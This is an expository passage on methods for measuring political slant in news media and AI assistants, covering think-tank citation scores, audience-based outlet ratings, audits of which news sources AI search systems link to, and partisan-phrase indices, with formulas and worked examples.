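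The model assumes that legislators and reporters differ only in ideology, and critics have mostly attacked this assumption. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why Do Politicians Cite Think Tanks?*, the law professor Orin Kerr argues that politicians cite think tanks to persuade, so they pick the most respectable source that agrees with them. Journalists, he says, cite them to inform, so they look for what they consider the reasonable range of views. Kerr expects the two kinds of citation to be correlated, but doesn't think they measure the same thing.

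The political scientist Brendan Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, describes several ways the think-tank scores could be distorted. Liberal groups may employ more of the subject experts whom reporters consult, often without quoting an opponent. Conservative groups may put more effort into promoting their work to Congress than to the press. The news also changes over time, and the scores for several newspapers rest on less than a year of articles from 2001 and 2002, when newspapers were heavily covering the response to the September 11 attacks. A reporter who balanced a Bush administration official with Amnesty International would have looked liberal, because the model counts Amnesty but not the official.

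The two-group example shows how large such an effect could be. Suppose the liberal group has better experts, so for anyone who wants to inform an audience, the odds of citing it rather than the other group are 1.5 times those for a legislator with the same politics. That adds 0.41 to the log odds, or about 10 points to the score, so the assistant that scored 67 should have scored about 57.

Groseclose and Milyo tested for this by adding measures of a group's scholarly quality to the model, such as whether its staff included "fellows" or economists and whether its website invited visitors to join. The average score moved by less than three points. Nyhan replies that some conservative think tanks have copied the outward signs of scholarship without being committed to it. He notes that these measures put the Family Research Council, a Christian advocacy group, in the same category as the RAND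 Corporation.

The citation counts give Nyhan some support. He names the Council on Foreign Relations and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities as liberal groups with expertise that reporters might seek. The outlets cited the first nine times as often as legislators did, as his argument predicts, but the second only half as often. Ideology has more trouble explaining why the outlets cited the National Taxpayers Union only a ninth as often as legislators did. They cited Heritage, which is more conservative by this measure, almost as often as legislators did. If the outlets had simply been avoiding conservative groups, the gap should have been larger for Heritage.

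Groseclose answered in *Left Turn* that the scores agreed with those that Gentzkow and Shapiro had calculated from newspapers' phrases. Nyhan checked the six outlets that both studies covered and found a correlation of 0.36. The correlation rose to 0.94 without the *Wall Street Journal*, which Groseclose wanted to exclude because of possible errors in the phrase data, but was −0.90 if the *Washington Times* was excluded instead. Six outlets are too few to show whether the two methods agree.

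### Which groups are on the list

Another objection, from the Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *More on Gloseclose and Milyo*, is that the media usually cite think tanks as authorities but often mention advocacy groups like the NAACP because the groups are themselves the news. The coding rules partly address this objection. In a reply to an earlier critic, published by Language Log (2004), Groseclose and Milyo described what would happen if they added the Conference of Catholic Bishops to the list. Most media mentions of the bishops concerned the sexual abuse scandal, and none of those would count. They would have kept 24 of the 57 mentions in Congress that they read.

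The blog's other, more serious point is that a group that works on one subject finds allies wherever it can, so the politicians who cite it may be a poor guide to its general politics. The ACLU, for example, scored 49.8, almost exactly at the centre. It had opposed a campaign finance bill that conservatives also opposed, and Senator Mitch McConnell alone made more than an eighth of the citations of the group. Without him, its score is 55.9.

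Critics also complained that the list of 200 groups was arbitrary and came from the website of a Republican activist. Groseclose and Milyo replied that an unbalanced list does not bias the results. If it contains too many conservative groups, both legislators and reporters will appear to cite more of them, and the comparison between them will stay the same. They compared this to studying arm length and height, where a sample with too many tall people still gives the right relationship. When they added the bishops and the National Association of Manufacturers to the list, the average score of eight outlets rose by only 0.46 points.

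That argument depends on legislators and reporters choosing among the groups in the same way, and one result suggests they don't. Good Authority's *More on the Groseclose-Milyo Measure of Media Bias* (2011) quotes a finding from Gasper, who removed the National Taxpayers Union and saw scores fall by almost nine points on average. That would lower the published average of 62.6 to about 54, much closer to the average voter. Leaving out one of the 200 subjects in the arm-length study shouldn't change the result so much. Anyone who uses the method should therefore remove each frequently cited group in turn and report how far the score moves.

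### Gelman on what the scores measure

In *Measuring media bias* (2007), the statistician Andrew Gelman was impressed by what Groseclose and Milyo had achieved on a difficult problem. But he thought "bias" was the wrong word, because it implies a deviation from the truth or from some unbiased position, and he didn't think they had measured either. Groseclose and Milyo had partly conceded this by inviting readers who dislike "bias" to substitute "slant". In one of their examples, *CBS Evening News* quoted an expert from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities on income inequality in the United States. Their method counts the citation as liberal, although they describe such facts as generally beyond dispute.

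Four years later Gelman, in *Thoughts on Groseclose book on media bias*, objected that the measure is indirect. A newspaper that writes "death tax" is sending readers a political message, which researchers can count. A citation of the Family Research Council only indicates that the newspaper might be taking that group's side. He concluded that if anything goes wrong in the model, there is no reason to believe the estimates. He also distinguished the claim that Fox is to the right of CNN from the stronger claim that Fox is near the centre and CNN is biased to the left. The stronger claim needs further assumptions.

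*Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn*, which Gelman wrote with Justin Gross and Cosma Shalizi, compares the scores to statistics on a company's workforce. A mismatch between a newspaper's sources and public opinion doesn't prove that the newspaper distorts the news, just as a company isn't proven to discriminate because its employees don't resemble the population. Likewise, a score of 67 is a reason to read an assistant's answers closely, but an auditor may find that the liberal group had the best data on the questions asked.

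### Applying the method to an assistant

No published study appears to have scored an AI assistant by the groups it cites. The nearest work, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), tested whether training a model on text written by people with a known slant would shift its politics more broadly. It fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 147 questions and answers from Heritage, the Cato Institute and the Tax Foundation, and separately on 92 from the Economic Policy Institute and the Center for American Progress. It rated the lean of the model's answers and did not count citations.

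An auditor trying the method would first need new data from Congress. The original counts end in 2002, before the Center for American Progress existed, and both parties have changed since then.

Many answers also name no group. If one answer in five named a group on the list, an auditor would need about 1,500 answers to collect 300 citations. The other 1,200 would not affect the score, however one-sided they were. An assistant may also tend to cite sources that the list omits. For example, if it cites university research for gun control and the National Rifle Association against it, the auditor will count only the second source, and the answer will look more conservative than it is. Lott and Hassett made this criticism of the original study. Groseclose and Milyo replied that legislators might cite sources in the same way, but nobody has checked whether assistants do.

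The invented assistant's first answer on the death penalty cited a civil liberties group and a victims' organisation. If we treat them as the liberal and conservative groups in the earlier example, one citation each gives a score of 50, with an interval wider than the scale from 0 to 100. The data would be even worse in practice. If the civil liberties group were the ACLU, which opposes the death penalty, it would score as almost perfectly centrist under the original counts, and the victims' organisation might not be on the list.

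A user's question can also determine which groups an assistant cites. Someone who asks for the Cato Institute's view of tariffs should get Cato's view, so an auditor can't infer slant from that citation. The audit should use questions that don't name a group or ask for sources from one side. When an assistant uses search, auditors also have to decide whether to count groups that appear only on the pages it links to. Groseclose and Milyo found 311 citations in the Drudge Report, a news site that mostly links to other outlets, but Matt Drudge had written the text around only five of them. Counting only the groups named in the answer is the better rule here, because the assistant did not write the linked pages.

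Language models sometimes invent sources, including plausible reports attributed to real think tanks. An auditor who only counts names will count an invented Heritage report as a real one, so someone has to check that each source exists and supports the claim. The auditor can then calculate the slant from the genuine citations and report the invented ones separately for each side, because inventing evidence mostly for conservatives is a different fault from citing conservative sources more often.

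The rule for ideological labels also needs to change. An assistant that tries to be fair may write "the libertarian Cato Institute" and "the liberal Center on Budget and Policy Priorities" every time. Under the original rules, the auditor would discard all of these citations. A better rule would be to calculate the score with and without them, and to compare how often the assistant labels groups on each side.

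The hardest problem is that a developer can easily produce a good score. Adding one line to the model's instructions, requiring it to cite a liberal group and a conservative group in every answer, would bring the score in the two-group example to 50. The assistant could still give a one-sided answer by spending four sentences on the civil liberties group's case for abolition and then adding only that a victims' organisation disagrees. Counting sentences would detect this, but that version of the measure gave the erratic results for *Good Morning America* and the *Washington Times*. A newspaper could also balance its citations for show, as Tuchman's reporters did with their quotations, but the whole newsroom would have to cooperate. Groseclose and Milyo also had the advantage of studying articles that reporters wrote before anyone scored them this way.

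The method works best for long research reports, in which an assistant searches the web and chooses dozens of sources on a policy question by itself. It is more reliable for comparing two assistants than for placing one of them relative to voters. Suppose a second assistant answers the same questions and cites the liberal group 20 times and the conservative group 25 times, for a score of 44. If the liberal group's better experts add 10 points to both assistants' scores, the 23-point difference between them does not change. But with so few citations, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 1 to 44 points, so the auditor could tell which assistant cites more like a liberal legislator, but not how large the difference is.

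## Measuring by the news outlets linked, scored by their audiences

An assistant that never names a think tank may still link to news outlets. An auditor can look up each outlet's political leaning, which researchers often estimate from the politics of its audience, and average the scores.

### From readers to a score for an outlet

Gentzkow and Shapiro used this approach in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2011). They scored each news website by the share of its visitors who were conservative, leaving out moderates. Most large sites had mixed audiences. The average conservative used sites whose visitors were 60.6% conservative, compared with 53.1% for the average liberal.

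In 2015 Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic, then researchers at Facebook, scored articles and outlets by the politics that about 10 million American users had stated on their profiles. Ronald Robertson and colleagues (2018) instead used voter registration records, which they matched to Twitter accounts, to score the Google results that appeared on 187 people's computers.

Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, extended this to about 129,000 websites. They matched over 1.5 million Twitter accounts to American voter records by name and location, and collected the links that those users shared between May 2011 and April 2022. A site's score is

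(r − d) / (r + d)

where r is the proportion of the panel's Republicans who shared the site at least once, and d is the proportion of its Democrats. The score runs from −1, if only Democrats shared the site, to +1, if only Republicans did. If 2% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats shared a newspaper, it scores (2 − 4)/(2 + 4), or −0.33. CNN's website scores −0.13, which means that Democrats were about 1.3 times as likely as Republicans to share it.

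Twenty states, home to 43% of the panel, had no party registration in the voter data, so the researchers used a commercial firm's estimate of each person's party. The estimate agreed with the registered party 94% of the time where they could check it. Their scores also correlate closely with the Facebook scores (0.94 across 398 sites).

Auditors can score an assistant by the audiences of the news outlets it links to, but its own audience isn't a useful measure. The politics of a newspaper's readers are some evidence of its slant because people tend to choose a paper that suits their politics, and publishers write for the readers they have. People choose ChatGPT for many other reasons, such as help with code or homework. If Republicans and Democrats used it at the same rate, it would score zero, even if all its answers on the death penalty favoured abolition.

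The invented assistant's first answer on the death penalty would get the score of the one newspaper it linked to. The answer it gave the next day contained no links, so it would get no score.

### Audience and content

An audience score describes an outlet's readers, whose politics may have little to do with a particular article. A report on a burst water main gets the same score as an editorial about abortion from the same outlet. The website of News 9, a television station in Oklahoma City, scores +0.30, and Wicked Local, a source of local news in Massachusetts, scores −0.39. Part of that difference probably comes from where their readers live. The formula also counts articles shared in order to criticize them, so a Democrat who posts a Fox News article to mock it moves Fox's score to the left.

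Yang and colleagues warn that a site with a score of zero is not necessarily politically neutral. The Democrats in their panel shared an average of 74.9 different sites, and the Republicans 54.5. A site that received the same fraction of each party's shares would therefore score (54.5 − 74.9)/(54.5 + 74.9), or −0.16. If we treat that score as the centre, CNN is very slightly to the right of it.

Other researchers use editorial ratings. AllSides, an American company, sorts outlets into five categories from left to right, partly by having reviewers from across the political spectrum assess them. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) uses seven categories and rates factual accuracy separately. These ratings reflect content, but they cover far fewer sites than audience-based scores do and depend on the raters' idea of the centre. DomainDemo's audience-based scores correlate at 0.77 with MBFC's ratings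 and 0.74 with AllSides's, so an auditor who switches between the two kinds of score will get different results for some outlets.

### The outlets that AI search systems link to

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) applied the DomainDemo scores to AI systems that search the web. The data came from a public website where people typed a question, saw answers from two systems and could vote for the better one. The site recorded 24,069 conversations with 12 models between March and May 2025. The models' answers contained 366,087 links, 9% of them to news outlets. Yang counted an outlet as left-leaning if it scored below −0.33 and right-leaning if it scored above +0.33.

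| Provider | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning | Gap between left and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% | 25.5 points |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 22.4 points |
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 14.2 points |

(The paper's text gives the centre shares of Google and Perplexity the other way round, but then neither row adds up to 100%.)

Yang describes the pattern as a pronounced liberal bias. Links to right-leaning outlets were rare, but the left-leaning shares are harder to interpret. A cut-off of 0.33 means an outlet counts as left-leaning only if Democrats were about twice as likely as Republicans to share it. By that standard, the *New York Times*, CNN and the *Guardian* are all in the centre. The lists of each provider's 20 most-linked outlets include nine left-leaning outlets in total. Only two, *The Atlantic* and PBS, are American news organisations.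 Six are foreign, including *Le Monde*, *The Hindu* and the Chinese portal Sina, and the ninth is Know Your Meme, a website about internet jokes. Americans who share *Le Monde* on Twitter are mostly Democrats, but a link to its coverage of French pensions is weak evidence of a system's slant in American politics.

The choice of cut-off can change the result substantially. Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news links. A cut-off that moved Reuters from the centre to the left would raise OpenAI's left-leaning share from 14.5% to 37.3%, even though the links were the same. Auditors can avoid this problem by reporting the average score or the whole distribution.

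Most questions in the data were about subjects such as technology, sport and entertainment, so the study measures which news outlets the systems use in general. An audit limited to political questions might find a different pattern.

Yang used the votes to test whether people cared which outlets a system used. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers linked to news, neither the leaning nor the quality of the outlets was significantly associated with which answer won. People tended to prefer the longer answer. A developer is therefore unlikely to learn from user ratings that a system's links lean to one side.

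### Google News as the reference point

Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, asked three models for the ten latest news articles on each of 24 topics, including the Gaza war and US tariffs. They did this every day for a week in May 2025 and ran the same searches on Google News as a reference point. They scored the outlets with MBFC's ratings, from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right).

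GPT-4o-Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet linked to outlets further to the right than those on Google News, while Gemini 2.0 Flash linked to outlets slightly further to the left. When the researchers told the models that the reader was left-wing or right-wing, along with details such as age and wealth, the outlets did not change significantly. Törnberg and Schimmel found that the same kind of information greatly changed answers to opinion questions. An assistant can evidently tailor its answers to the user without changing its sources, so auditors have to test both.

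These results are compatible with Yang's, because an assistant's links can lean left overall and still be to the right of those on Google News. Several earlier audits found that Google's news results lean left. Jaidka and Furniturewala (2025), whose work Yang summarises, sent over 80,000 queries to Google News and to a search tool built on GPT-4o, and found the AI tool slightly less left-leaning.

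Another reference point is the public. Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues found that the average leaning of the sources ChatGPT cites was close to the population's. The average can be near the centre even if the assistant rarely links to right-leaning outlets, because most of its links may go to outlets in the middle.

### Subtracting the slant of the available articles

If most of the articles on a subject come from left-leaning outlets, a random selection of links will lean left too. To measure what the assistant contributed, auditors need to subtract the slant of the available articles from the slant of the articles it linked.

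Suppose an assistant answers questions about the death penalty, and 24% of its news links go to left-leaning outlets, 75% to centrist ones and 1% to right-leaning ones. The gap between left and right is 23 points. The auditor collects the articles that were available on the same questions and finds that 22% came from left-leaning outlets, 74% from centrist ones and 4% from right-leaning ones, a gap of 18 points. The assistant's selection therefore added 5 points to the gap already present in the available articles.

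Subtracting the gaps can also hide a large relative drop in one side's share. The left-leaning share rose only from 22% of the available articles to 24% of the links, but the right-leaning share fell from 4% to 1%. Right-leaning outlets' share of the links was therefore a quarter of their share of the available articles. A conservative publisher would care more about that ratio than about the 5-point difference between the gaps, so the auditor should report both.

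Small samples make the difference unreliable. If p is the left-leaning share of n links and q the right-leaning share, the standard error of the gap is

√( (p + q − (p − q)²) / n )

With 100 links, the standard error is 4.4 points, so the 95% interval for the 5 points that selection added runs from about −4 to 14. With 1,000 links, it runs from 2 to 8. Both intervals treat the 18 points as exactly known and the links as independent. Several links in one answer usually come from the same search, so the true uncertainty is larger.

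Robertson and colleagues made a similar comparison for Google in 2018. They calculated the average leaning of the results on a page, first with equal weights and then with more weight on the top results. The weighted average was further to the right, so Google tended to place results that leaned further right higher on the page.

### Whether the model prefers the outlet or the article

A model might choose left-leaning outlets because of their articles' content or because it recognises their names. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations using news articles from 2024 labelled left-leaning or right-leaning. Language models cited left-leaning sources considerably more often than traditional search methods did. In controlled experiments, the models favoured outlets known as left-leaning, not left-leaning content. They could identify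 an outlet's politics almost perfectly from its name but had difficulty inferring them from an article.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which a model had to choose one of three articles about the same event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet according to AllSides. The model saw only the titles and text in one condition, and also saw the outlets' names in the other. Since the articles were the same, any systematic difference in its choices between conditions came from the names. Most models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets when they saw the names. Instructions to avoid bias barely reduced this preference and sometimes strengthened it.

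Auditors could use this design on an assistant's search tool by giving it the same death penalty article under the names of different newspapers. But a preference for certain names isn't necessarily political, because the model may have learned that some outlets are more reliable, and reliability is hard to separate from political leaning. In Yang's data, between 90% and 96% of each provider's news links went to outlets with high quality ratings. If more of the highly rated outlets have left-leaning audiences, a system that selects purely for quality will appear to lean left.

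To separate political slant from reliability, auditors can compare outlets with similar reliability ratings. *Wikipedia's news sources show a moderate liberal leaning* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study that found such a leaning among the news sources cited in English Wikipedia, even after accounting for their reliability. But a more reliable selection of outlets is not always further left. In the audit by Minici and colleagues, GPT-4o-Mini linked to outlets that were further right and more factually reliable than those on Google News. The reliability ratings are also open to dispute. Yang's ratings come partly from NewsGuard, a company that some conservatives accuse of rating right-leaning news sites too harshly.

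Testers sometimes try to simplify the choice by giving the model a fixed list of outlets. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) reports a test with a list of ten. ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN, and rarely Fox News, the *New York Post* or the *Washington Examiner*. Gemini's preference was less clear, but it ignored the list in 99.4% of cases, so the test provided almost no evidence about which of the ten it preferred.

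### Licences and blocked websites

Commercial agreements also affect which outlets appear. For *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research, a progressive British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools and analysed over 2,500 links. It found that ChatGPT used the *Guardian*, a left-leaning newspaper, as a source in 58% of its answers, the conservative *Telegraph* in 4% and the *Daily Mail* in none. Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini used the BBC, Britain's most popular news outlet.

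Those percentages may reflect licensing and access to content rather than a preference by ChatGPT for left-leaning newspapers. IPPR points out that the *Guardian* has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, and that the BBC has tried to stop AI companies from using its content. But the agreement can't fully explain the *Guardian*'s prominence, because Google's Gemini used the newspaper in 53% of its answers. Products from the same company can also differ. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, used the BBC for 52.5% of the queries that produced a summary.

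Minici and colleagues tested the effect of licences more directly. They listed 68 outlets with publicly known OpenAI partnerships and found that GPT-4o-Mini ranked these outlets higher and gave them more of its links than the other systems did. They didn't compare the same outlets before and after signing, so the partners may have done better for other reasons. The *Guardian* again complicates the finding, because it was less prominent in the models' lists than on Google News even though it had become an OpenAI partner three months earlier.

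Auditors therefore need to state what they mean by "available". Suppose left-leaning articles lead right-leaning ones by 25 points among everything published about the death penalty, but by only 18 among the articles the assistant can read, because several left-leaning newspapers block its search tool. If the lead is 23 points among the articles the assistant links to, the assistant is slightly to the right of the press as a whole and to the left of the articles it could choose from. The comparison with the whole press describes what users see, including the effect of absences the developer didn't cause, such as the BBC's. The comparison with the readable articles describes how the assistant selects.

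### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

Outlet scores work badly for websites that are new or that hide who runs them. In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit of seven chatbots through Politico. The audit used election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites made to look like local news. The chatbots cited at least one such site in 48.2% of the 168 answers, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site.

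The rate was 70.8% for ChatGPT and 29.2% for Grok, with the other five in between. If NewsGuard divided the answers equally, each chatbot gave 24, so these rates represent 17 answers for ChatGPT and 7 for Grok. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between Claude, with 12, and Gemini, with 10, could easily be. Because NewsGuard built the prompts around the partisan sites, the 48.2% doesn't measure how often voters would encounter such a site when asking their own questions. Novaknown notes that NewsGuard sells a browser extension that labels unreliable sources, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

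The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard acknowledged that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. If those networks published three times as many relevant articles as the right-leaning ones, chatbots with no preference would have produced roughly the same ratio.

NPR found a similar network a month later. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT cited the sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) summarises the details. When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 stories on that site were about McCann. ChatGPT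 cited the network in 19 of NPR's test responses, about half.

An audit based on DomainDemo would miss many of these sites. DomainDemo's data end in April 2022, and The Alaska Independent, one of the sites in NewsGuard's audit, registered its address in May 2026. An auditor who drops outlets without scores would lose some of the most partisan links in the sample. It is better to report the share of unscored links and have someone read the sites that appear most often.

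These sites also complicate an obvious remedy for the models' preference for certain names, which is to hide the outlets' names while the model chooses its sources. This would stop the model from favouring the *New York Times* over the *New York Post* because of their reputations, but it would also stop the model from using reputation to choose Reuters over the Kalamazoo Beacon.

### What the assistant does with a source

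A link shows that the assistant pointed the user to an article, but not how the assistant used the article. A link to a Fox News story would get the same score whether the answer used the story to support an argument for the death penalty, to rebut that argument, or to give the date of an execution.

The answer and its sources can also lean by different amounts. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in a memo (FDD, 2026) that AI answers are often more balanced than the sources they cite. It warns that users who click through to check a claim may read something more partisan than the answer. According to CyberScoop's *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence*, FDD found that answers to 70% of neutral questions about the conflict between Israel and Gaza cited Al Jazeera. Yang's method would count Al Jazeera as left-leaning. But FDD is concerned about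 state influence, since Qatar funds the network, and a scale from Democrat to Republican can't measure that.

Sometimes the linked article doesn't support the answer at all. Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai (2025), whose study Yang also summarises, asked Microsoft Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. Copilot relied heavily on professional news outlets, but it misreported or misattributed what many of them had written. Its links would have scored well for quality even where its answers were wrong.

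Auditors can partly address this by reading a random sample of the linked articles alongside the answers. For each link, they can record whether the article supports the claim it is cited for, and whether the assistant uses it to argue for a side, to argue against one, or only to supply a fact. These records would show whether an assistant links to conservative outlets mainly to correct them, whereas an average of outlet scores would count those links as balance.

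## Measuring by wording: comparing answers with the speech of each party

The two American parties often use different names for the same thing, and auditors can count how often an assistant uses each party's names. This works even for answers that name no think tank and link to no newspaper. It is also more direct than scoring links, because the assistant wrote the words itself.

The standard example of partisan wording is the choice between "estate tax" and "death tax". In Congress in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Newspapers differed in the same way. The *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax" that year, and the more conservative *Washington Times* only 1.3 times as often.

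Republican leaders worked hard to get their members to say "death tax". A senior staffer explained that "estate tax" sounds as if it hits only the wealthy, while "death tax" sounds as if it hits everyone. An assistant may write "death tax" only because the phrase was common in its training text, but it still sounds to readers as if the tax hits everyone.

### From speeches to a list of phrases

Gentzkow and Shapiro used data from Congress to choose the phrases for their index of newspaper slant. They removed very common words from the text of the 2005 Congressional Record and reduced the rest to their roots, so that "war on terror" and "war against terror" counted as one phrase. Then they counted how often each party used every phrase of two or three words.

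Next they dropped phrases that would be useless for judging newspapers. Legislators often say "yield the remainder of my time", but reporters almost never write it. "Third quarter" is very common in newspapers but has no political meaning. They kept a two-word phrase only if it had appeared in between 200 and 15,000 newspaper headlines from 2000 to 2005.

They ranked the remaining phrases with a chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the parties' use of a phrase departs from equal rates:

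χ² = (r·d′ − d·r′)² / [(r + d)(r + r′)(d + d′)(r′ + d′)]

Here r and d are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and r′ and d′ are their uses of all other phrases of the same length. If both parties use a phrase at the same rate, the top of the fraction is zero. (The textbook version also multiplies by the total number of phrases, which doesn't change the ranking.)

A simple ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would work badly. If one Republican says a phrase three times and no Democrat says it, the ratio is infinite, although the pattern could easily be chance. The chi-squared statistic accounts for the amount of evidence. If both parties had spoken the same amount, its textbook version would be about 3 for that phrase and about 272 for "death tax".

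Gentzkow and Shapiro kept the 500 highest-scoring phrases of each length, 1,000 in all. Some of them are rival names for much the same thing:

| Subject | More common among Democrats | More common among Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on the property of people who have died | estate tax | death tax |
| President Bush's plan for Social Security | private accounts | personal accounts |
| Lower taxes | tax breaks | tax relief |
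| Military policy after 2001 | war in Iraq | war on terror |

The list fits what we know about party strategy. In a 2005 memo, the Republican consultant Frank Luntz told candidates to say "personal accounts" and never "private accounts".

### From phrases to a score

To turn phrase counts into a score, Gentzkow and Shapiro needed to know how the use of each phrase changes with a speaker's politics. They measured a legislator's ideology, y, by George W. Bush's share of the two-party vote in the legislator's state or district in 2004. For each phrase p, they calculated its share of all the listed phrases that a legislator used, and fitted a straight line through the results:

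share of phrase p = aₚ + bₚ × y

The intercept aₚ is the predicted share for a legislator whose district cast no Republican votes. The slope bₚ is how much the predicted share changes from that district to one that voted entirely Republican. It is positive for Republican phrases and negative for Democratic ones.

For a newspaper, the shares fₚ are known but y is not. The index is the value of y whose predicted shares come closest to the newspaper's actual ones:

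slant = Σ bₚ(fₚ − aₚ) / Σ bₚ²

A phrase with a slope of zero adds nothing to the sum, and phrases with steep slopes count most.

Suppose an auditor asks an assistant many questions about repealing the estate tax. The answers contain 500 uses of phrases on the list, including 22 of "death tax" and 28 of "estate tax". To keep the arithmetic short, assume that all the other phrases have slopes of zero.

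| Phrase | a | b | Share f | b × (f − a) | b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| death tax | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.044 | 0.00144 | 0.0036 |
| estate tax | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.056 | 0.00144 | 0.0036 |
| Sum | | | | 0.00288 | 0.0072 |

The slant is 0.00288/0.0072, or 0.40. The assistant writes like a legislator whose district voted 40% Republican.

Now suppose some users write "death tax" in their questions and the assistant repeats the phrase, so that it uses each name 25 times. Both shares are 0.05 and the score is 0.50. Swapping three phrases out of 500 has moved the assistant's score to that of an evenly split district, although its arguments have not changed. An index of 1,000 phrases would reduce the effect but not eliminate it. Auditors can test for it by asking the same question with each party's name for the tax, and again with a plain description of the tax.

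### How well the index worked on newspapers

Gentzkow and Shapiro first tested the index on the legislators themselves, comparing each legislator's score with how their district had voted. The correlation was 0.61. Squaring that gives 0.37, so ideology accounted for about 37% of the variation in legislators' scores and the other 63% was noise. If newspapers' scores are equally noisy, any one newspaper's score is only a rough guide to its slant.

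They also compared the scores with ratings from users of Mondo Times, a media directory, and found a correlation of 0.40. A higher correlation was unlikely because most newspapers had only a few ratings and the users were judging opinion pages as well as news.

Readers' politics provide stronger evidence. Where Bush's share of the local vote was 10 points higher, newspapers' slant was about 0.015 higher, more than a third of a standard deviation. Random noise would not correlate with local votes like this. Within the same local market, newspapers with more Republican language also sold relatively better in Republican zip codes.

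Readers' preferences explained roughly 20% of the variation in slant. The owner's identity explained about 4%, which Gentzkow and Shapiro could not distinguish from zero. If 63% of the variation is noise, readers' preferences explain about half of the rest. To check whether newspapers had shaped their readers' politics instead of following them, Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted local politics from church attendance, which a newspaper's slant is unlikely to affect. Their estimate of how readers' politics affect slant was similar.

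On this evidence, newspapers used the language their readers preferred. An assistant does the same for individual users when it repeats their terms.

### Why small samples exaggerate differences

If two parties speak exactly alike and 1,000 rare phrases each occur once in the record, chance determines which party used each phrase. A researcher who takes the counts at face value will conclude that the parties have completely different vocabularies for the subjects those phrases cover.

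*Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2016) showed that this fault had distorted the history of partisan language. The paper studied congressional speeches from 1873 to 2016, which contained 287 million uses of about 508,000 phrases. It measured partisanship by how well a listener with no prior idea of a speaker's party could guess the party from a single phrase.

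To test the standard method, they assigned speakers to parties at random and ran the calculation again. The labels now meant nothing, so the correct answer was 50%. The standard method gave results far from 50% in every period, and the size of the error changed with the amount of speech in the record. When they applied the method to the real parties, it implied that language had been much more partisan in the past than it is today. Discarding rare phrases still left a substantial bias, even when they removed 99% of the phrases.

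One correction scores each speaker's phrases by how everyone else in Congress used them, so a phrase that only one person says can't count as evidence of that person's party. The other treats a phrase as having no partisan meaning unless the data contain enough evidence that it has one. With random party labels, both methods gave results close to 50%.

The corrected history is very different. A listener who heard a one-minute speech (about 33 phrases after common words are removed) could guess the speaker's party correctly 54% of the time in 1873–75, 57% in 1989–90 and 73% in 2007–09.

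AI auditors risk the same mistake when they look for differences between two sets of answers. Suppose they collect the answers an assistant gave to 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, then list the phrases that appear mostly in one set. The list will be long by chance even if the assistant treats everyone alike. They should shuffle the party labels many times and check whether the real difference between the sets is larger than the differences after shuffling.

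A score based on a fixed list of phrases from Congress is imprecise when the sample is small. In the tax example, 500 uses of listed phrases give a standard error of 0.12, so the 95% interval around 0.40 is 0.17 to 0.63. With 5,000 uses, the interval narrows to 0.33 to 0.47. The average newspaper in Gentzkow and Shapiro's study used the phrases over 13,000 times in a year.

This method doesn't work for a single answer. If an answer contains five listed phrases, one of them "death tax" and none of them "estate tax", the formula gives 2.17, which corresponds to an impossible Republican vote share of 217% in a district. Even members of Congress, who have strong reasons to use their party's language, don't reliably reveal their party in a minute of speech.

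### Rozado's test of AI models

Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) was, to his knowledge, the first study to apply the method to AI text. He used the same chi-squared statistic on congressional remarks from 2010 to 2022 to list 1,000 two-word phrases for each party. The Democratic list included "gun violence", "minimum wage" and "voting rights". The Republican list included "illegal immigrants", "tax increases" and "religious freedom".

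He tested 20 conversational models. Each one wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics, in response to prompts such as "Discuss ways in which the U.S. could refine its policies" on housing or immigration. Each also wrote 15 short texts about each of 290 politicians, judges and journalists. That makes 5,160 texts per model, enough to avoid relying on single answers.

Instead of estimating a slope for each phrase, Rozado compared whole distributions with a quantity called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P be the shares of the phrases in the model's text and Q the shares in one party's speech. Let M be the average of the two, phrase by phrase. The divergence is

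JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

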